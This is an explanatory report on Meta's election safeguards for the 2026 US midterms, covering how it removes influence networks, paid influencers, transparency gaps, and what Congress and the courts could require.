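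It is unclear whether she filed her complaint, and no outcome is known. The FEC told Pleasanton Weekly, which had asked about a separate complaint against Wahab, that it cannot discuss open complaints.

The FEC could not have investigated before the election in any case. It needs four commissioners to open investigations, issue fines or write rules, and it fell below that number on 1 May 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). The law still applies, and the FEC can enforce it once it has enough members, as Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service. Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026) reported that a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate on 1 December 2026. If confirmed, they would bring the commission back to four members, but any enforcement action would then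 need all four votes.

### How Meta finds a network

Wahab's staff could not settle the matter from the comments. An account with one friend and three posts could belong to a neighbour who had just joined Facebook, or to a contractor who ran hundreds of them. Meta has records that can show the difference. Its investigators look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour roughly as follows, judging from the cases in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026):

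1. They look for technical traces that accounts share, such as devices, internet addresses and the way their web links redirect.
2. They map the connections between accounts, including who runs the same Pages and who comments on whose posts.
3. They compare posting patterns. In one network, accounts posted identical text in very quick succession, which suggested that a script controlled them.
4. If the accounts are working together and using false identities, Meta removes the whole network, including its Pages, groups and ads.
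5. Staff and software then watch for the operators' return, and Meta publishes technical details to help other companies find them.

Accounts don't break this rule just by sharing an internet address or repeating a message. Volunteers in a campaign office might use the same wi-fi and paste in the same text, but they would not break the rule if they posted under their own names. Meta doesn't have to decide whether the claim about Wahab was false, because the rule concerns deception about who is posting. The rule is about networks, so it is harder to apply to a lone invented persona such as Emily Hart.

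AI has made some of these clues less useful. Meta found generative AI in every network it described in August. A commercial operation in Israel used an AI service to write comments that suited each post, so investigators could not rely on finding repeated text. Meta believes its methods still work, because the operators' behaviour and technical traces exposed them however good their content was. That is plausible, but the report covers only networks that Meta caught, so it would not include an operation that had learned to avoid these methods.

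Operators can also buy accounts that look established. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be kept until they were old enough to seem genuine. Comments from accounts like these might not have made Wahab's staff suspicious.

### Networks that targeted Americans

Meta counts 200 networks removed since 2017. Russia was the most common origin, with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. The United States was the most frequent target. The total does not show how many networks Meta missed, and a network of a dozen accounts counts the same as one of more than a thousand.

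Four of the networks in the August report did the following in the United States:

| Origin | What Meta removed | Activity in the United States | Followers in all target countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts | Posed as American activists, students and designers; ran meme accounts about US politics, some of them anti-Republican | About 79,400 on Instagram |
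| Russia | 69 Facebook and 14 Instagram accounts, 58 Pages, 3 groups | Promoted the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev and surveyed Americans' views of him | About 8,000 for Pages, 900 on Instagram |
| Israel (commercial) | 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, 4 Pages | Directed a small cluster of bots at New York's mayoral campaign | About 32,500 for Pages, 248,000 on Instagram |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts | Imitated local news outlets and argued for military support for Ukraine | About 500 on Instagram |

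The Iranian network came closest to interfering in the midterms. Its operators messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose joint posts, but nobody accepted, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Meta called the network's reach "moderate", which is more than most state-backed operations achieve. A fake Russian think tank in the same report had about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. But some of the 79,400 accounts that followed the Iranian memes may not have belonged to American voters, or even to real people.

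An earlier Iranian operation used accounts posing as political scientists to criticise US foreign policy in English, and other accounts to spread their posts. Meta removed it in late 2025, before it had built a real audience.

The Chinese networks in Meta's recent reports targeted Asia. One asked people in Taiwan to submit complaints about domestic affairs, and another used AI-generated personas in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, according to SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*. But in the second quarter of 2026, Google closed 1,763 YouTube channels that it linked to China. These channels posted in English as well as Chinese about Chinese and US foreign affairs (Google, 2026).

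Meta's August report mainly covers the first half of 2026, so it leaves out the last months of the campaign. The company's account of the networks it removed in the autumn, like its figures on removed posts, will probably not appear until 2027.

### Fewer warnings from the government

The US government used to give Meta some of its leads. In September 2020, for example, Facebook removed a small Russian network behind a fake news site called Peace Data after a tip from the FBI.

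Much of the federal work on foreign influence has since ended. In February 2025, then Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, December 2026) noted that the government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

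Nobody has published a count of the warnings that Meta received before and after these cuts. Where Meta explained in August how it had found a network, it credited its own investigations or, for the fake think tank, information from OpenAI, but no US agency. This is consistent with a drop in government tips but does not prove one, because Meta did not explain how several investigations began. Meta still shares information with the government, and told Axios that it had given US law enforcement what it knew about the Iranian network.

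Tips from other companies can replace only part of what the government provided. OpenAI can see what people ask its models to write, and Meta can see who runs a group of accounts, but neither can intercept a foreign agency's orders. Without the government's help, Meta is more likely to find an operation only after it has started posting.

### Paid influencers and where the money stays hidden

An influence campaign can get real people to post instead of using fake accounts. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Jackson and Hendrix that Storm-1516, a Russian operation, uses influencers much as marketing companies do. It makes up a story, has influencers introduce it to people likely to believe it, and waits for those people to repeat it.

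Linvill and his colleagues followed 11 such stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including one in which his wife bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. They counted posts on X that mentioned both Zelenskyy and a distinctive word, such as "Cartier", that had almost never appeared with his name before. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of all posts about him in the week after it appeared. The count doesn't measure whether people believed the stories, and it could include posts that mocked or corrected them.

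Researchers also linked Storm-1516 to an AI-generated video attacking James Talarico. The video attracted little attention on X until larger verified accounts shared it 12 hours later, and then received more than 850,000 views (Corbeil and Ferentinos, 2026, *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*). Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour would not work well against real people who shared such a video under their own names. Some people who help such operations may not know whom they are working for. In late 2025, Meta described how Russian operators had hired unwitting freelance social media managers.

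American campaigns pay influencers too, and federal law generally lets them. Meta's rule dates from 2020, when the company began letting US candidates pay creators for posts. Creators had to disclose the partnership through Facebook's branded content tools, according to Axios' *Facebook says political candidates can use paid memes* (2020). Law Street Media explained that the company did not count these posts as ads because it earned nothing from them. Meta's plan for the midterms does not mention paid influencers.

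Under that rule, what voters can see depends on how the money travels:

| What the campaign pays for | What voters can see |
| --- | --- |
| An ordinary political ad on Facebook or Instagram | The sponsor's name on the ad and an entry in the Ad Library |
| A creator's post, which the campaign then pays Meta to boost | The same as for an ordinary ad |
| A creator's post, which the creator declares | A notice on the post but no entry in the Ad Library |
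| A creator's post, which the creator does not declare | Nothing |

Meta cannot easily catch creators who break the rule, because the payment doesn't pass through its systems. FEC rules don't cover payments to influencers, and the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rules apply to posts that promote commercial products, not candidates, according to the Brennan Center. The FEC considered the question in 2023, but its draft rule covered only posts that someone pays a platform to promote (Axios, *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers*, 2023). Campaign Legal Center asked for a broader rule in October 2025, when the commission had too few members to write one (*CLC Petitions FEC to Require Disclaimers on Influencers' Paid Political Ads*, 2025).

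Fortune (2026) reported in August that only California and Texas required creators to disclose campaign payments, and that California was considering fines for those who didn't. According to Jackson, California's existing rule was hard to enforce. In other states, creators could usually endorse a candidate for money without disclosing the payment, and some told reporters that campaigns had asked them to hide it, according to Political Wire (2026).

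*How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026) reports that a fifth of Americans, and 37% of adults under 30, regularly get news from influencers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that both parties use paid creators and that Representative Barry Moore of Alabama complained to the FEC in June. One creator paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California told the newspaper that he wanted clearer disclosure laws.

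Campaign finance records don't establish who paid whom. In the same California race, Semafor examined accounts that Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, had flagged. The real accounts among them did not appear as recipients on the disclosure forms of another candidate, Xavier Becerra. They may have been unpaid, or paid by someone other than Becerra's campaign.

Meta could make declared payments easier to trace by adding every paid post for a candidate to the Ad Library, whether or not the campaign boosts it. This would not expose creators who lie about being paid, but journalists could compare the entries with campaigns' spending reports and ask about any discrepancies.

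### Names, Pages and proof of identity

Under the "real-name" policy in question 6, Facebook asks people to use the name they go by in everyday life. It doesn't check identity documents when they join, but it may ask for them later if it suspects that an account is fake. Instagram and Threads allow pseudonyms.

Meta checks political advertisers more strictly and requires a verified "Paid for by" notice on their ads, but dishonest advertisers still got through. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* identified 63 scam advertisers, who seem to be behind the ads that Dingell and Pfluger raised with Zuckerberg. Meta disabled some of their accounts, in some cases only after they had spent over $1 million.

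Pages that don't advertise have to reveal much less. Facebook shows when someone created a Page, what it used to be called and which countries its managers are in, but not who funds it. Several networks in Meta's August report show how operators can get around this:

- Russian operators prepared Pages months before Hungary's election, posted real news on them, and renamed them all just before the campaign began.
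- The Iranian operators connected only through US and Canadian internet addresses, so a check based on location could have placed them in North America.
- A network in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, ran patriotic ads with no political content to attract followers. It then showed those followers political posts, which needed no authorisation because they were not ads. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages, and it had spent only about $21,400 on ads.

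The French and Spanish case is the most worrying for question 7, because the same method would work for an American group that wanted to hide its donors. Meta could require anyone who runs a large Page that regularly posts about US candidates to verify who controls it, even if the Page never buys a political ad. This would burden people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a government employee who criticises her employer. Meta could reduce that burden by checking identities privately and publishing only the names of organisations.

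### The operations centre and the officials' channel

Meta's Election Operations Center seems to be the current form of the "war rooms" that the lawmakers remembered. Its specialists in threat intelligence, data science, engineering, research, operations and law watch for abuse in real time. Meta has run such a centre for elections around the world since 2018. The company has not published how many people worked there for the midterms, when the centre opened or how many incidents it handled.

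Question 5 was about how election officials report false posts to Meta. Meta's plan for the midterms does not describe a dedicated channel for these reports, its staff or its response times, though such a channel may exist privately. State and local officials do have a well-documented way to reach voters, called Voting Alerts. They have used it to send Facebook users in their area more than a billion notifications about registration and voting. Voting Alerts help officials give voters accurate information but don't let them report false posts.

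Local election officials need a direct channel to Meta more than they did in 2020, when CISA forwarded their reports of false voting information to the platforms. CISA had stopped doing this by the 2022 midterms, well before the cuts of 2025. A county clerk who sees a post with the wrong closing time for a polling station now needs her own way to reach someone at Meta. If she has only the ordinary report button, her report may look much like any other user's, even though she knows the correct time.

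### What $30 billion does and does not cover

Meta's closest public answer to question 1 is in its election fact sheet, which says the company has spent over $30 billion on safety and security in a decade, "including to protect elections". Meta's 2024 fact sheet put the total at more than $20 billion since 2016, so the company added roughly $10 billion in about two years, compared with an average of around $2.5 billion a year before that. Both totals are rounded, but they don't suggest that Meta cut its overall safety spending.

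Meta's safety and security spending totals don't show what happened to election spending, because they also cover work on scams, terrorism, spyware and child exploitation worldwide. In one anti-scam operation described in the August report, for example, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other items and helped police make 63 arrests. If Meta spent $5 billion on safety in a year, a US election budget of $100 million would be 2% of the total, and one of $25 million would be 0.5%. Meta could have cut its election budget from $100 million to $25 million while the total kept rising.

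No comparable public figures exist for Meta's US election staff in 2020, 2024 and 2026. Even a full answer from Meta could mislead, because the lawmakers asked only for people dedicated to US elections. Many people in the operations centre probably do other work for most of the year. An investigator who usually works on scams might spend October on fake political accounts and not appear in the count. Hours worked on US elections would be a better measure than the number of dedicated staff.

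### An outside assessment of the platforms

On 22 October, twelve days before the vote, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published an assessment of the policies, public commitments and product features of Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. This kind of assessment can show what companies have promised and disclosed, but not how quickly Meta removes a fake account.

ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) concluded that transparency had not kept up with the spread of AI through the platforms. Companies had launched some AI features only months before the election and had disclosed little about how far AI had replaced human oversight. They had also cut back fact-checking and their trust and safety teams. These main findings cover the platforms as a group, but they describe Meta well, since it ended its fact-checking in the US and gave much of its moderation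 to language models.

ISD also assessed platforms before the 2024 presidential election, including the resources they devoted to election work, and found the same lack of transparency, according to the Social Science Research Council's *US Election Platform Preparedness*. The January 2025 changes therefore cannot be the only reason for Meta's secrecy about its election staff.

Meta is more open about influence operations than about its staff or its AI systems. For each network it removes, it usually publishes the number of accounts and their followers, targets and methods, while Google's bulletin gives most operations two or three sentences. But Meta chooses what to disclose. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to platforms' data that American researchers lack. ISD argued that without similar rules in the United States, companies have little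 incentive to open their systems to scrutiny.

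## What Congress can demand of Meta, and what it did after the letter

The 19 lawmakers could not force Meta to open its records. Any member of Congress may send a company questions, but the company may ignore them, as Meta seems to have done with the nine in this letter. To compel an answer, Congress needs a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. In August 2026, Republicans led all the committees that could issue one.

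Meta would also have risked little by answering carelessly. The federal law against false statements covers what people tell Congress in an investigation under a committee's authority, but it probably doesn't cover a reply to members who write on their own behalf.

### How a subpoena works

A House committee issues a subpoena by majority vote, or lets its chair issue one. The minority party can win that vote only if some majority members join it. In July 2025, for example, three Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee voted with Democrats to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. No Republican signed Mullin's letter, so a similar vote on Meta was unlikely.

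The committee also needs a legislative purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not investigate people merely to expose them. A committee considering a law on deepfakes could easily justify asking how Meta handles them.

If a company refuses to comply, the full chamber can hold it in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. Democrats could not count on President Trump's Justice Department to prosecute Meta, so a civil lawsuit would be the more realistic threat. The Senate brought one against the head of Backpage, a classified-ads site, after a subcommittee demanded documents in 2015 on how the site screened ads for signs of sex trafficking. He argued that the First Amendment protected those editorial decisions. A judge ordered him to comply in August 2016, though an appeals court later set the ruling aside because the dispute was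 over. Despite his resistance, the subcommittee got its documents in about a year. On a similar timetable, a committee that subpoenaed Meta in early 2027 would get answers well before the 2028 election.

Most companies comply sooner. In February 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Meta over its contacts with the government about content moderation. He scheduled a vote that July on holding Zuckerberg in contempt, then dropped it when Meta produced more documents.

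A subpoena can compel existing documents and testimony but not new research. Meta must have budgets and staff lists, so a committee could get much of what the lawmakers asked for in question 1. If Meta has never studied whether Community Notes changes people's beliefs, a subpoena cannot produce that part of the answer to question 8.

Federal agencies can also compel companies to produce documents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents on recent AI security incidents. Democrats in Congress had no such power over Meta that month and sent more letters.

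### The letters of October

Four senior Democrats wrote to technology companies about two weeks before the vote: Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner, and Representatives Jim Himes and Joseph Morelle, who had also signed Mullin's letter. They urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their election security efforts, as quoted by Targeted News Service, a Washington news agency. DiMolfetta reported in his article on the companies' "backsliding" that the four wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content.

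Warner told reporters on 21 October that he had sent a "fairly testy letter", probably the same one, to 25 of the largest technology companies. He accused them of breaking a promise to remove or clearly label AI-generated election fakes, and said they had "hugely failed at this", according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*.

He was presumably referring to the accord on deceptive AI that technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024. It was voluntary, and its title limited it to that year's elections, so it gave Warner a moral argument but no legal one. Companies did reply when he asked about it in 2024, while he chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and he published their answers that August (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies*, 2024). Companies may take a letter more seriously when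 its sender can subpoena them, though one comparison can't establish that.

The October letter came too late for much to change. A company could have moved staff to election work within two weeks, but it could hardly have built and tested a new system for finding deepfakes.

The No Kings suspension prompted further demands:

- On 22 October, Senators Chris Van Hollen, Ron Wyden, Jeff Merkley, Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy asked whether Meta's systems could tell political organising from suspicious activity. They also asked whether Meta had discussed the movement with the Trump administration.
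- On 26 October, 14 state attorneys general asked when Meta had learned of the suspension, whether people had reviewed it and whether other election-related accounts had suffered the same fate. They wanted answers by 29 October.
- By 28 October, Representatives Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin had also written to Meta. They complained that its glitches seemed to "disproportionately impact the political opponents of President Trump", in a passage from an MS NOW report that a Mastodon user, JamesWNeal (2026), quoted.

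The details of the senators' and attorneys general's letters come from IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026).

The attorneys general had more leverage than the members of Congress because state consumer protection laws generally let them demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand, but in this case they only made a request.

By early December, there was no known public reply from Meta to any of these letters, no known hearing on its election safeguards, and no known bill resulting from Mullin's letter.

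### The committees in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms. They will take control and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes its chair, though the party can choose someone else.

Morelle is the only signer of the August letter in line to lead a committee with a direct interest in Meta's election work. He was the senior Democrat on House Administration, and Raskin on House Judiciary, according to *Ranking Members Raskin, Morelle Demand Answers* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). Frank Pallone held the same position on Energy and Commerce, according to Targeted News Service. In the Senate, Padilla was the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee and Warner on Intelligence, according to *Padilla, Warner, Colleagues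 Press DOJ on Fair and Legal Deployment* (Office of Sen. Alex Padilla, 2026).

| Committee | Democrat in line to lead it | Why it matters to Meta | Signed the August letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House Administration | Joseph Morelle | Federal elections | Yes |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | Online platforms and consumer protection | No |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | Free speech and antitrust law | No |
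| House Oversight | Robert Garcia | Can investigate almost any subject | No |
| House Intelligence | Jim Himes | Foreign influence operations | No |
| Senate Rules | Alex Padilla | Federal elections | House members only |
| Senate Intelligence | Mark Warner | Foreign influence operations | House members only |

Adam Smith, another signer, was the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, which has little to do with Meta. Nancy Pelosi did not seek re-election. Mullin, Debbie Dingell and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, so they could press Pallone to take up the nine questions.

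Any investigation of Meta will have to compete with others for the committees' attention. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations has a category for platforms, privacy and elections, but its latest entries, from 22 and 23 November, all concern the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia had just reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid questions about its compliance with export controls. Three of Mullin's co-signers, Greg Casar, Dingell and Seth Magaziner, were among the lawmakers who reacted. Several Republicans also wanted answers from Nvidia, which makes that investigation easier to pursue than one into Meta's election safeguards.

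### What a law could require

Even if Democrats controlled both houses, they could not simply order Meta to bring back fact-checking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted platforms' freedom to remove posts or show them to fewer people. It sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a platform exercises editorial judgement, much as a newspaper does, when it selects and ranks posts under its own content rules. The First Amendment protects that judgement, and a government may not override it to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

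Florida and Texas wanted platforms to leave more speech up, but the same principle would help Meta resist a law that required it to remove more speech or attach a fact-checker's verdict it did not want to publish.

Meta's use of language models complicates this slightly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on the model to classify posts as hateful. Meta has a good answer, because its staff write the rules that its models apply. Its case would be weaker for a feed that only predicts what each user wants to see, a question the majority left open.

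Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, also protects Meta. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides state laws that conflict with this rule. If someone posted a fake speech by James Talarico on Facebook, Talarico could sue its maker for defamation but would almost certainly lose a defamation suit against Meta. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects Meta when its own AI tool makes an image. It may not, because the content then does not come entirely from a user.

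Congress could amend or repeal Section 230, but that would not make most political lies illegal. The First Amendment protects many false statements, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who falsely claimed to have won a military medal.

State deepfake laws have run into both obstacles. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade site, reports that more than 30 states had some kind of framework for election deepfakes by the autumn, and that federal courts had struck down laws in Montana, California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds. Most of the state laws apply to the people who make or spread a deepfake, not to platforms. Some apply only for a short time. Texas's law covers videos published within 30 days of an election, so it would not cover one posted in July about a candidate in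 November.

California, Meta's home state, went further and passed a law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, the kind of duty that question 2 was about. In August 2025, a year before Mullin wrote, federal judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the law. He also struck down a companion law against distributing election deepfakes. He had earlier called that law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" because it caught so much satire.

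No federal law specifically regulates election deepfakes. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed banning deceptive AI-generated media of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news, but Congress has not passed their bill. Lawmakers have also struggled to pass other AI safeguards. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House relied instead on a voluntary accord with AI developers. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Mills noted that it had no federal enforcement mechanism.

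The agencies have done little more. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate applies regardless of the technology used. That year the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring AI disclosures in political ads on television and radio. It never adopted the rule, which would not have covered Facebook.

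Narrow laws are more likely to survive in court. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images shared without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress could try something similar for lies about voting procedures. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law that made Meta act within hours when an election official reported a false polling date would therefore be easier to defend than a general ban on deepfakes of candidates. It would cover an American version of the fake Irish news bulletin, but not the Talarico ads.

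Congress can also require some disclosure. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, so Congress could probably require paid influencers to do the same. Courts are more likely to block a law that requires reports on moderation. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because those judgements are controversial. By that reasoning, Congress could more safely require Meta to publish its election staffing than to report how much "misinformation" is flagged through Community Notes.

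Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Most would first need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

### Whether the lawmakers were pressing Meta to censor

Officials who cannot legally ban speech may still get it removed by pressuring the companies that carry it. The best-known evidence for critics of such pressure is a letter Zuckerberg sent to Jordan on 26 August 2024, in which he wrote that Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta to censor Covid-19 content and that Meta had changed its enforcement afterwards. Pringle (2024) reports in *Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content* that he called the pressure wrong and regretted not having been "more outspoken about it". The White House replied that it had encouraged "responsible actions" and that companies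 should make "independent choices".

The letter also gave an example more relevant to the midterms. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned Meta about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning Joe Biden's family. When the *New York Post* published a story alleging corruption in that family, Meta showed it to fewer people while it waited for fact-checkers. Zuckerberg wrote that this was a mistake and that Meta had changed its policies to prevent a repeat. Americans had therefore already lost this safeguard, the down-ranking of stories awaiting review, by the time Meta ended fact-checking in January 2025.

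The critics' case does not depend on explicit threats. Meta loses almost nothing by removing one stranger's post, but it could lose a lot by angering people who may soon write its privacy, antitrust and AI laws. In August 2026, Meta could see that Mullin's co-signers might be in the majority within five months. They had also made their preferences clear by complaining that Meta was removing and down-ranking less than before.

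A person whose post Meta removes has little recourse. A lawsuit against Meta would probably fail because the First Amendment protects its right to remove the post. Suing the officials is also hard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions or were likely to cause more. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Three justices dissented, arguing that one of the users had proved enough to sue.

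These are serious arguments, though Zuckerberg's letter is less decisive than it looks. He also wrote that "it was our decision" whether to take content down. He was writing to a committee chair who had threatened him with contempt the year before, and that pressure may have led him to condemn political pressure in the letter.

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not coerce it into punishing someone else's speech. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *NRA v. Vullo*, also from 2024. The National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of pushing insurers to drop it because of its support for gun rights, and said she had offered to go easy on one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's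 tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

Mullin's letter falls well short of coercion on those measures. Its tone was critical, but it asked for information and did not demand the removal of any particular post, and its 19 signers had no power to punish Meta. Meta has not responded publicly, which hardly suggests that it felt threatened. In his office's press release, Mullin argued that voters have "a right to know" whether what they see online about candidates is real.

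A federal appeals court had already considered a tougher letter. In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon, criticising it for promoting a book that she said spread Covid-19 misinformation and asking it to review its algorithms. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the court found that she had probably tried to persuade Amazon rather than coerce it, partly because one senator alone could not penalise the company.

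Asking for information can still be coercive. Ken Paxton, then Texas's attorney general and later Talarico's opponent, demanded records from the watchdog group Media Matters after it reported that ads on X had appeared beside Nazi content. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a block on his investigation because he had probably been retaliating for the group's reporting. Democratic chairs will face the same risk in January if they use subpoenas to punish Meta for its moderation policies.

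Republicans have also asked Meta about election information, with different aims. On 13 May 2026, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg and the heads of six other companies about AI chatbots. They worried that chatbots gave voters wrong information and that a small bias, repeated to tens of millions of people, could shape an election. They asked how the companies judged the "partisan balance" of their sources, whether anyone had audited answers about candidates, and how quickly the companies corrected errors (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026).

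Lawler and Gottheimer also wanted a written promise that the companies would not down-rank official campaign and congressional websites in political answers. Here they went further than Mullin, who did not ask for a policy change. A campaign website is a good source for a candidate's positions, but not for checking whether the candidate's claims are true. Both men, as sitting members of Congress, would also have benefited from the promise.

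In October 2025, ten Democrats and one Republican, Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey, asked Meta, X, YouTube and Reddit what share of their accounts were probably bots and how many of the foreign ones dealt with politics (Office of Rep. Foster, 2025). Dingell and Dan Goldman signed both that letter and Mullin's later one.

A committee that takes up the matter in 2027 could start by asking for numbers of this kind, which do not require Meta to defend its view of what is true. It could ask for figures on wrongful removals as well as missed violations, so that Meta could not satisfy it just by removing more content. It could also require Meta to list every request from a federal official to remove political content, from the Biden years to the present, which would address both Jordan's concern and the No Kings Coalition's.
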